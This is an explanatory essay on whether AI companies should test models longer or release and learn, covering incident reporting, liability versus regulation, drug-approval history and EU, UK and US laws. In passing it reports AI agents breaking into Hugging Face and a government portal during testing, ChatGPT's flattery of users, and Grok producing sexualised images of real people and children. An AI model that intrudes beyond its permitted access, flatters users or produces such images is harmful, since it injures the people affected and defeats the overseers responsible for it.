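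The 38.3% includes incidents reported by Microsoft's engineers as well as customers, and most incidents were technical failures, so it is not the share of harmful chatbot answers that users reported. Among the serious cases that Chen and colleagues studied in depth, 85.5% involved slow services or failed installations. Only 14.5% involved bad output, including 3.8% in which a content filter had malfunctioned. Users often reported the bad output themselves, perhaps because a monitor can easily measure a delay but may not detect that a fluent answer is wrong.

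User reports are more useful when someone collects them. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in a million, or 100 of a product's 100 million daily conversations. If one affected user in 100 complains, the company receives one complaint a day. A different employee may read each complaint, and each may look like an isolated case. After a month there are about 30, and anyone who reads them together can see the pattern.

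Dai and colleagues propose a system for finding harms that tests miss, called aggregated individual reporting. Anyone affected by an AI product, including a user's relatives, could describe what happened and attach the conversation. The organisation running the system would look for patterns and act when it found a serious one. The proposal draws on the American system for reporting side effects of vaccines, where reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, were frequent enough after COVID-19 vaccination to warrant further investigation. A hospital could use a similar system to discover that its AI note-taker tends to make mistakes about medicines that patients must take on a schedule.

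Voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is, because most people never report anything and an organised campaign could produce thousands of complaints. Some of the people at greatest risk may not complain, because someone who believes a chatbot's claim that he is a genius has no reason to think it is faulty. Reports from family members would therefore be especially valuable. Dai and colleagues know of no public system for collecting voluntary reports about AI that is in mainstream use.

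Security researchers and other outsiders can report flaws too, sometimes for a reward. They are good at finding faults that a skilled person can reproduce. Wiedermann-Moeller, for example, traced the activity of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Dai and colleagues point out that companies usually deal with such reports one at a time. A company does not learn from fixing one jailbreak whether a hundred ordinary users have met the same weakness by accident.

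American pilots and air traffic controllers can report close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. An AI company could likewise record each time a filter stopped a dangerous reply that the model had written. The record would show that the model's own training had failed and that only the filter had protected the user. The company could also record staff warnings, such as the April 2025 testers' feeling that the model was off, and check later which had been right.

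Such a record has to include more than the conversation. Sidhu and colleagues recommend also keeping technical details, such as what an agent did and which permissions it had, and the decisions people made about the product. OpenAI's April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked harmless alone. Without a history of those changes, engineers might have seen that ChatGPT had become too flattering but not known which change to undo.

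## Is it better to test longer or to release and learn?

Testers will never find every fault. Some people therefore argue that a company should release its product early and learn from what happens, because further testing adds little. Others answer that a company that cannot foresee the dangers should be slower to expose the public to them.

### The arguments for early release

OpenAI calls its policy "iterative deployment". It releases a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and uses the experience to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The company argued that a gradual transition lets people see the benefits and drawbacks for themselves and gives governments time to write rules while the stakes are relatively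 low.

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says it used to expect AGI to arrive in a single jump. It could then prepare only by practising on weaker models, treating them with more caution than they seemed to need, as it did when it held back GPT-2. It now expects many small steps. If each model is only slightly more powerful than the one before, experience with today's model is a good guide to the next, though it may mislead if the next model turns out to be very different.

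OpenAI's best recent evidence for releasing and learning comes from a model that it had trained to work on one task for a long time. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a limited internal trial revealed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The case shows that use can reveal what tests miss, but it supports a small trial much more than a launch to hundreds of millions of people, because OpenAI kept the model inside the company and could cut off access at once. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, a day before it told the public that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

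In his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues more broadly that people should be free to try new technologies without asking first, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm will follow. He thinks a regulator who plans for every worst case will also prevent some of the best ones, and that few people will notice the loss because the products will never have existed. He also argues that people adapt to new technologies. When portable cameras caused alarm about privacy in the 1890s, for example, society developed manners and laws to deal with them. He would leave most harms to the courts and consumer protection law, but he accepts precaution where a harm is likely, immediate, and either catastrophic or impossible to undo.

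His approach depends on somebody acting once the harm appears, and companies can be slow to act. After the first known warning, Facebook took almost five years to ban the commander of Myanmar's army.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a company that holds its model back may protect people only until a rival releases a similar one, and hospitals and banks need to prepare in any case. But they also say that slowing change can provide valuable time. They object to people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake, such as those who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. These arguments do not justify launching a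 chatbot two weeks sooner.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool that the American software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate when Epic checked it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Only use in real hospitals exposed the fault, as supporters of early release can point out. But a hospital could have learned the same thing at much less risk by running the tool for a few months without showing doctors its predictions, and comparing them with what happened to patients.

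### The arguments for testing first

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is obvious, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He recalled that an early British commission on the motor car worried most about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

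People can become dependent on software within months. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Some had become attached to the flattering manner that OpenAI was trying to correct. Correcting it before launch would have been far easier, because no users were attached to it yet.

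Collingridge, whom supporters of longer testing often cite, doubted that anyone could forecast a technology's effects well, and a longer test is still a forecast. He advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct, keeping alternatives available and looking actively for mistakes. For AI, this favours a limited, reversible release with the old model still running, rather than a year in the laboratory or a launch to everyone at once.

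The argument for waiting is stronger when a harm cannot be undone. A company can restore an old model in a day, but doing so won't bring back someone who has died. If it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy, and the company can't withdraw it whatever it later discovers. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when an action is irreversible and better information is on the way, waiting has value even for someone who does not mind taking risks, because acting now gives up the chance to use that information. A month's delay does not have this value if the company runs no new tests.

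*A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies this argument to the most extreme case, human extinction. MIRI is a Californian organisation that expects superintelligent AI to endanger humanity. OpenAI had named "embracing uncertainty" as a principle and said that it learns from deployment. MIRI replies that if there is a decent chance of human extinction, uncertainty is a reason to wait, because nobody would survive to learn from the mistake. This will not persuade people who think the chance is negligible, and it has little bearing on a product such as a homework chatbot, but it does identify a real gap in OpenAI's reasoning.

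Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accepts gradual release but objects to the company's version of it. Brundage, who worked on GPT-2, said that its staged release was already an example of iterative deployment, not excessive caution that OpenAI later outgrew. As Fortune (2025) reports, he argued that the company's new statement pushed it towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He and OpenAI therefore disagree about the burden of proof, which matters because such evidence usually comes after someone has been hurt.

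### Amodei's 60 to 90 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for model capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He set out possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require a company that had built a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could extend the wait. The company would not have to withhold the model from customers during that time.

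Amodei is worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model helps to build a better one, which then helps to build the next. A developer can replace a faulty chatbot, but if a model with a hidden fault has helped to design its successors, they may share the fault, and withdrawing the original would not remove it from them. Waiting before using a model this way gives people time to study it. The delay also mainly affects the developer, whose research slows down, while customers lose little at first.

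Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days. In a passage quoted in Reece's *Today's AI safety posts* (2026), Amodei argues that even this wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) contrasts the two figures and points to investor pressure on AI companies. Anthropic has also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and Amodei says it will wait longer if its safeguards are not ready.

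Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, tried to estimate what such waits would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median results from the group's model:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
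| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland stresses that the figures are very uncertain, and they assume that companies apply the wait to every improvement. He estimates the effect of the postponed training run at only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. He supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, along with a pause in AI research while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because AI has benefits and he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

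OpenAI has meanwhile moved towards earlier checks. Its *AI progress and recommendations* accepted that the whole field might have to decide whether to slow down as self-improving systems came closer. In September 2026, after its agents' break-ins that summer, OpenAI went further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, these would be "safety cases", full arguments backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI admits that nobody can yet write one as rigorous for AI. A company can follow this policy and still release its finished models gradually.

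### Checking beforehand or paying afterwards

Thierer would let the courts deal with most harms after they occur. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell examined when that works. Under liability, a company pays for the harm it has caused, and the prospect of paying should make it careful. Under regulation, it has to meet safety rules before any harm occurs. Shavell compared the two by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

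**Who knows the risk.** Shavell favours liability when the company knows more about the risk than the regulator, because the company can choose the precautions that are worth their cost, while a regulator would often choose badly. This favours liability for chatbot makers, which have the transcripts and test results. But companies know only what they look for, and for a time OpenAI's investigators were not looking for self-harm. A regulator doesn't need to know what a company will find to order it to look. Developers of AI agents also have the logs, but they know little about the systems their agents might enter. A government may know more about the weak points of its power grid and who is trying to attack it.

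A company cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages deters it less when the possible harm is larger than that. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has an agent with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million, but the company can expect to pay only $50 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $200 million on a precaution that removed the danger, even though the precaution is clearly worth that much. Chatbots mostly harm one person at a time, and a large company can pay for that. A small company may not be able to, and Character.AI has already filed for bankruptcy.

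A company has less incentive to prevent harm if it can escape lawsuits. Victims may not sue if each has lost only a little, if years have passed or if they can't prove the cause. A family that finds months of chatbot conversations on a dead child's phone can sue, though causation is hard to prove, but someone whose chatbot gave slightly wrong advice about a medicine probably never will. The problem is worse with agents. Hugging Face reported an attack without knowing whose agent was responsible, and Australia could not have sued over the Medicare portal before it learned of the intrusion. If a company pays for only one harm in ten, it has a tenth of the proper incentive, unless courts multiply the damages to make up for harms that never lead to a lawsuit.

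Courts spend money only when someone who has been hurt sues, but inspectors have to check safe companies as well as dangerous ones. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and a government that insisted on approving each one would need many skilled staff and would delay harmless fixes. Inspecting how a developer tests its products would cost less. Similarly, a regulator could visit the few developers whose models most AI agents run on, since it could not visit every business that uses an agent.

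On this analysis, liability can prevent much of the harm from chatbots if their makers are rich and victims can identify the cause. The argument for checks before release is stronger for agents, mainly because the damage could be larger and harder to trace. Liability is also slow. Meta agreed to change Instagram under its settlement with the states nearly five years after its research leaked.

Shavell thought that many risks call for both regulation and liability. He also explained why obeying the rules should not protect a company from being sued: a company with that protection would have no reason to do more than the rules require. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei, who likewise asks for regulation "in addition to" existing liability and rejects the view that liability is enough. Mowshowitz calls liability a vital tool but thinks its incentives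 are insufficient. Amodei's position is notable because a company like his would gain from a law that made compliance a complete defence.

### When does another fortnight of testing pay?

A simple calculation can show what the disagreement depends on. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. A company has a new version of a chatbot ready and is considering *w* more days of testing. The other quantities are:

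- *p*, the chance that the new version has a serious flaw;
- *q*, the chance that the extra testing would find the flaw, so that the company could fix it before release;
- *r*, the number of harms the flaw causes per user per day;
- *T*, the number of days the flaw would stay live after release;
- *h*, the cost of one harm;
- *b*, the benefit that one user gets from the new version in one day.

With *N* users, the delay costs *N* × *b* × *w*. On average, the extra testing prevents harm worth *p* × *q* × *N* × *r* × *T* × *h*. *N* appears on both sides and cancels out, because a larger audience multiplies the benefits and the harms alike. Waiting therefore pays if

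*p* × *q* × *r* × *T* × *h* > *b* × *w*.

Dividing both sides gives the number of user-days of benefit that one harm must outweigh:

*h* ÷ *b* > *w* ÷ (*p* × *q* × *r* × *T*).

Testing is worth more when a company responds slowly. Suppose *p* is 0.2, *q* is 0.5, *r* is one in a million, and the company tests for 14 more days. If the flaw would stay live for 60 days, the extra testing is worthwhile only if one harm outweighs 14 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.000001 × 60), or about 2.3 million user-days of benefit. If the company would remove the flaw in five days, one harm must outweigh 28 million user-days.

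To turn this into money, suppose that the new version is worth 10 cents a day more to each user than the old one:

| Days the flaw stays live | A case with a similar delay | User-days one harm must outweigh | Equivalent at 10 cents a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The GPT-4o update of April 2025 | 28 million | $2.8 million |
| 60 | None; the example above | 2.3 million | $230,000 |
| 105 | The invented homework chatbot | 1.3 million | $130,000 |
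| 1,825 (five years) | Instagram's wait to make all teenagers' accounts private, if the plaintiffs are right | 77,000 | $7,700 |

The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million. By that standard, waiting the fortnight is worthwhile in every row if the harm is a death. At a benefit of $1 a day, the five-day figure rises to $28 million, so waiting is no longer worthwhile even to prevent deaths if the company really is that fast. For a harm that costs its victim $1,000, such as a lost booking, waiting is not worthwhile in any row at either daily benefit.

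*T* is the sum of the detection, decision and remedy delays, so a company can make early release safer by shortening any of them. It should also have to show that it has done so. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is a poor guide to how quickly companies will fix other faults, because few are so easy to notice. A regulator could reasonably ask for longer tests from a company that has been slow before.

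The benefit *b* is easy to overestimate. Users who wait for a new version usually still have the old one, so they lose only the improvement. For a first product of its kind, such as a tool that finds cancers doctors miss, the loss would be much greater.

### Where the rule fails

The largest problem is that nobody knows *r* before release. Suppose that each user has one conversation a day. If 10,000 test conversations reveal no fault, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000, or it could be one in a million. If the flaw is live for 60 days, longer testing is better at the higher rate when one harm outweighs about 7,800 user-days of benefit, but at the lower rate one harm must outweigh about 2.3 million.

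*q* also changes as testing continues. The first fortnight may find half of the serious flaws and the second only another tenth. If *q* is 0.1, a harm must outweigh about 12 million user-days to justify the second fortnight. For a dependence that grows over months, *q* may be close to zero however many prepared questions the testers use. A company worried about such a harm should use the time to follow a small group of volunteers, or release the product to a few people and watch them closely.

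The calculation also uses averages, which make little sense for a catastrophe. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, the harm would not occur at a steady daily rate, and fixing the model would not end it. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm gives an answer that depends almost entirely on guesses. For dangers like these, a company should set a limit in advance and refuse to release a model that exceeds it, however large the benefits.

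Waiting can also be unsafe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so another two weeks of the same testing could have done more damage than a release with safeguards. During a delay, users may also switch to a rival's worse product. The company then loses income without making the public safer, which is a good reason for rules that apply to every developer.

Finally, in this calculation, small conveniences for some people can cancel out a harm to someone else. The women and children in Grok's sexualised pictures received none of the benefit. A parent could accept every number and still object that nobody asked her permission to include her child in the experiment.

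### Lessons from medicines, and their limits

Governments have required tests of new medicines for decades, so medicine has a long record of both releasing too early and testing too long. The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, in 1957. More than 10,000 children were born with severe damage, often to their arms and legs, before the company withdrew the drug in November 1961. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve it. The American distributor had given out samples for trials, but the FDA counted only 17 affected births.

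Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide is a famous success of testing before release, but it also depended on the drug's release elsewhere. She held the drug back because the evidence of its safety was poor and, later, because of reports of nerve damage. She did not know that it caused birth defects. The delay saved American children because doctors in Germany and Australia, where the drug was already on sale, discovered the harm in the meantime. If every country had waited without doing better tests, the extra time would have revealed much less.

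Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, passed the required trials and went on sale in 1999. In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 patients found more heart attacks among those taking Vioxx than among those on an older drug, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. It withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as with a placebo. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

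Under the rule, Vioxx had a *T* of more than five years, including over four years after the first strong sign of harm. A few more weeks of testing in 1999 probably wouldn't have changed the outcome, but a trial designed to measure heart attacks or a faster decision in 2000 might have. Merck had reasonable scientific grounds to doubt the comparison with naproxen, as Meta did to doubt its surveys, but that doubt was a reason to start a decisive trial immediately.

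Approving a drug late also kills people, though nobody can identify which ones. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could have saved 10,000 American lives a year if the United States had not delayed its approval. But practolol also damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens, injuries that Americans avoided because of the delay. Its maker withdrew the tablets from general use in 1975.

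In 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues studied a 1992 law that sped up drug approvals by letting the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. They estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner. Even if the faster reviews caused all the harm from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe, they estimated the loss at no more than about 56,000 years. By these estimates, the faster approvals were worth it. But in the same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a review deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. Faster approval therefore looks like a clear gain when it comes from hiring more reviewers, but not when it comes from rushing decisions.

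Drug testing is an imperfect model for AI testing. A tablet's ingredients stay the same from month to month, but a chatbot may be given new instructions and tools, which make its earlier test results out of date. A drug trial has a defined disease and a measurable result, while people use the same chatbot for tax returns, homework and grief. Most drugs can harm only the people who take them, but an AI agent can damage a stranger's computer. An AI agent could also get out of its test environment before release, which an untested drug cannot do by itself.

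Some differences between chatbots and drugs favour quicker release for chatbots. A company can replace a faulty chatbot everywhere within a day, while patients may keep old tablets in a cupboard for years. It can also collect evidence faster, since it might recruit as many trial participants in an afternoon as a drug company does in three years. But a chatbot update can reach hundreds of millions of people over a weekend, while a new drug reaches patients slowly, through doctors who can watch for side effects.

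Drug companies usually test a new medicine on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then several thousand, and the results at each stage decide whether they may go on. AI developers could do the same in less than the ten years it often takes. Kapoor and colleagues found that clinical trials are slow and ask how researchers could make them quicker without making them worse. A company could have 5,000 consenting adults use its chatbot daily for two weeks, measure their sleep and mood as well as their satisfaction, and decide beforehand which result would stop the launch.

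## Which laws require a safety assessment before release?

Drug companies run staged trials because they cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it. A social media company or the maker of a general-purpose AI model needs no such approval in the European Union, Britain or the United States. Lawmakers there have mostly imposed weaker duties, which require a company to assess the risks before a launch but let it judge for itself whether the product is safe enough. Lawyers call such advance duties ex ante regulation.

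### New features on social media platforms

Frances Haugen gave evidence to the British and European parliaments in the autumn of 2021, while each was working on a law to regulate online platforms. She had copied slides about Instagram's research on teenagers, written when Instagram was about nine years old. Both laws require companies to consider such risks earlier than that.

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) puts its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the serious risks of their service every year and "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. An outside auditor checks their compliance once a year, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

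Britain's *Online Safety Act* (2023) also covers much smaller services. A company must reassess the risk of illegal content before making "any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation". Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, it can ask a court to order the service blocked.

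Neither law sets a score that a new feature has to reach, and a company doesn't have to wait for the regulator's answer before launching. The company also decides first whether a change is "significant" or its impact "critical".

### TikTok Lite

In April 2024 TikTok released TikTok Lite, a version of its app for slow connections, in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for Amazon vouchers or PayPal gift cards.

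The European Commission feared that the TikTok Lite rewards scheme would encourage addictive behaviour, especially in children. On 17 April it gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment, and TikTok did not comply, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the scheme. TikTok suspended it two days later, according to Decision Marketing's *TikTok waves white flag over ‘addictive’ Lite Rewards*. On 5 August, 105 days after opening proceedings, the Commission announced in *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024) that TikTok's promise never to bring the scheme back was now legally binding.

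TikTok had failed to make the required assessment, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU*, but the Commission closed the case without a formal decision on that point. Silicon UK's *TikTok Withdraws Rewards Programme From EU After DSA Probe* reports that TikTok did not concede it had broken the law.

The case shows how a duty to assess can speed up a response. The Commission only had to ask for a document that should already have existed. It did not have to prove that the scheme had made any child addicted, which researchers might have argued about for years, as they have with Instagram.

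But TikTok gave up little, since the scheme was new and ran in only two EU countries. The Commission has had more difficulty with TikTok's main product. On 6 November 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok had not properly assessed how its "For You" feed can lead people through one video after another about sadness, isolation or body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The feed is older than the law, so TikTok never had to assess it before launch.

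### Grok's images of real people

Elon Musk's social media platform X includes xAI's chatbot Grok. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did. Vergnolle (2026) says in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample of 20,000 images, so the true number could also be lower.

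| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X and gives it until 9 January to explain itself |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation |
| 14 January | X says that xAI has restricted the editing of images |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens its own investigation |
| 3 February | Ofcom says that its investigation does not cover xAI |
| 17 February | Ofcom announces tests of X and Grok using its own accounts |
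| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its case to illegal content and complaints |
| Early December | Neither regulator has reached a decision |

Both regulators want to know what X assessed beforehand. The European Commission is examining whether X sent it a special risk report before adding Grok's functions (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). DW reported that a senior Commission official said there were grounds to believe X had made no such assessment.

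Vergnolle examined three of X's annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item" because it believed its controls were working. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a "related system" under Article 34. The Commission has not ruled on this, but her argument is persuasive, because people could ask Grok for a picture in a post on X and Grok would publish it in its reply. X's 2026 report acknowledges that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce. However, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that X's report mostly treats such images as something people make elsewhere and bring to X.

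After X introduced restrictions on 14 January, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for services where users share content with one another. Ofcom can therefore ask whether X assessed the risk of sexual deepfakes spreading on its platform, but the law limits its power to investigate a standalone chatbot that creates them, as MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) explains. Grok's separate app could have produced the same images. In February 2026 the British government said it would close this gap.

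Ofcom has not issued even a provisional finding that X broke the law, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It discovered that some users who had not verified their age could see pornography on X. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content without deciding whether X had broken those rules.

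The TikTok Lite case took 105 days, while both Grok cases have lasted more than ten months. TikTok removed the feature, which left little to dispute. X kept Grok and changed it, so regulators have to judge whether the earlier assessment and the new safeguards were adequate. A duty to assess seems to work fastest when a company has no assessment to show and can easily abandon the product.

The EU has meanwhile passed a more direct rule. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the ban covers apps designed for this purpose and any other system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images because it lacks reasonable and effective safeguards. The law does not name a test, but a company that releases an image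 generator without testing its safeguards now risks selling a banned product. Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced the existing one. Her doubt is fair in the case of X, but the ban also applies to AI companies that do not run a large platform.

### The EU's rules for AI models

The AI Act's other duties before release depend on what a system is for or how powerful the underlying model is. Companies that sell AI for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring or policing, will have to check that it meets certain requirements before putting it on the market. In many cases they may do this themselves. Lawmakers have postponed these duties because the technical standards were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for most such uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI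 Act*.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by red-teaming it, and reduce the risks found. The Act leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer.

A code of practice published in July 2025 explains some of the Act's requirements in more detail. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs the safety chapter promises to decide in advance which risks it would not accept, to send the Commission a report on each model at about the time of release, and normally to bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created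 legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but the Act still applies to Meta.

The Commission does not approve models before release. But since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A narrower law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026.

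SB 53 applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. The law doesn't require any particular test, and the state cannot block a model's release. It can fine these companies up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

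SB 53's definition of a catastrophe leaves out most of the harms that have led to lawsuits. It requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, which excludes Adam Raine's death and the Tumbler Ridge shooting. But the law does cover models that a company uses only internally, which most rules about release do not. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use.

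New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban and follows California's approach. Sidhu and colleagues note that it also adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. If auditors only confirm that a company followed its published plan, a company with a weak plan will pass.

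| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms with 45 million EU users | The company's own assessment before risky new features; a yearly outside audit | No prior approval, but the Commission can order urgent measures |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services on which users share content, and search engines | The company's own assessment before significant changes | No prior approval, but a court can block a service |
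| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models above 10²⁵ calculations | Tests, including red-teaming; the voluntary code adds a plan and outside evaluators | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | A published plan and a summary of results | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | A published plan | No |
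| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A published plan and, from 2028, a yearly outside audit | Not through the audit, which is not tied to a launch |

### Companion chatbots and the duty of care

The state laws on frontier models do little for a teenager who confides in a chatbot. California and New York have separate laws on companion chatbots, but neither requires a test before launch. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that offer these chatbots to have a published procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images for them. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, is similar but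 shorter.

A stricter California bill, AB 1064, would in effect have required a safety assessment before release. It would have let companies offer a companion chatbot to children only if the chatbot was not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025 because he thought it might lead to a complete ban on such products for minors. Sixteen days later, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s.

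Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care that would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors when they design, develop and run chatbots. Companies would also have to test for such harm and publish the results. The group points out that no federal law specifically requires this now, although 86% of American children aged 9 to 17 use AI. It also cites an analysis that found large AI companies had kept only half of the general safety promises they made to the White House in 2023.

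A duty of care is flexible because lawmakers do not have to list every danger in advance. OpenAI could hardly have argued that emotional dependence on ChatGPT was unforeseeable, because one of its own researchers had worried about such effects since 2020. But a company may not learn what counts as reasonable care until a court rules on it, after somebody has been hurt. The duty to test and publish partly makes up for this.

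The group argues that such a law would probably have led OpenAI to find and fix the faults in ChatGPT for Teens before launch. This is plausible for the missing alerts to parents, which outside testers noticed after only an hour with a new account, but less plausible for dependence that develops over months.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, before and after release. It also asked how they make money from users' attention and how they approve new characters. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, which lets it compel answers without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It can't use the study to set a safety standard or stop a product. The answers could still be useful,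 because outsiders often can't tell whether a company failed to test for a harm or tested for it and released the product anyway.

### The bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for frontier AI, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

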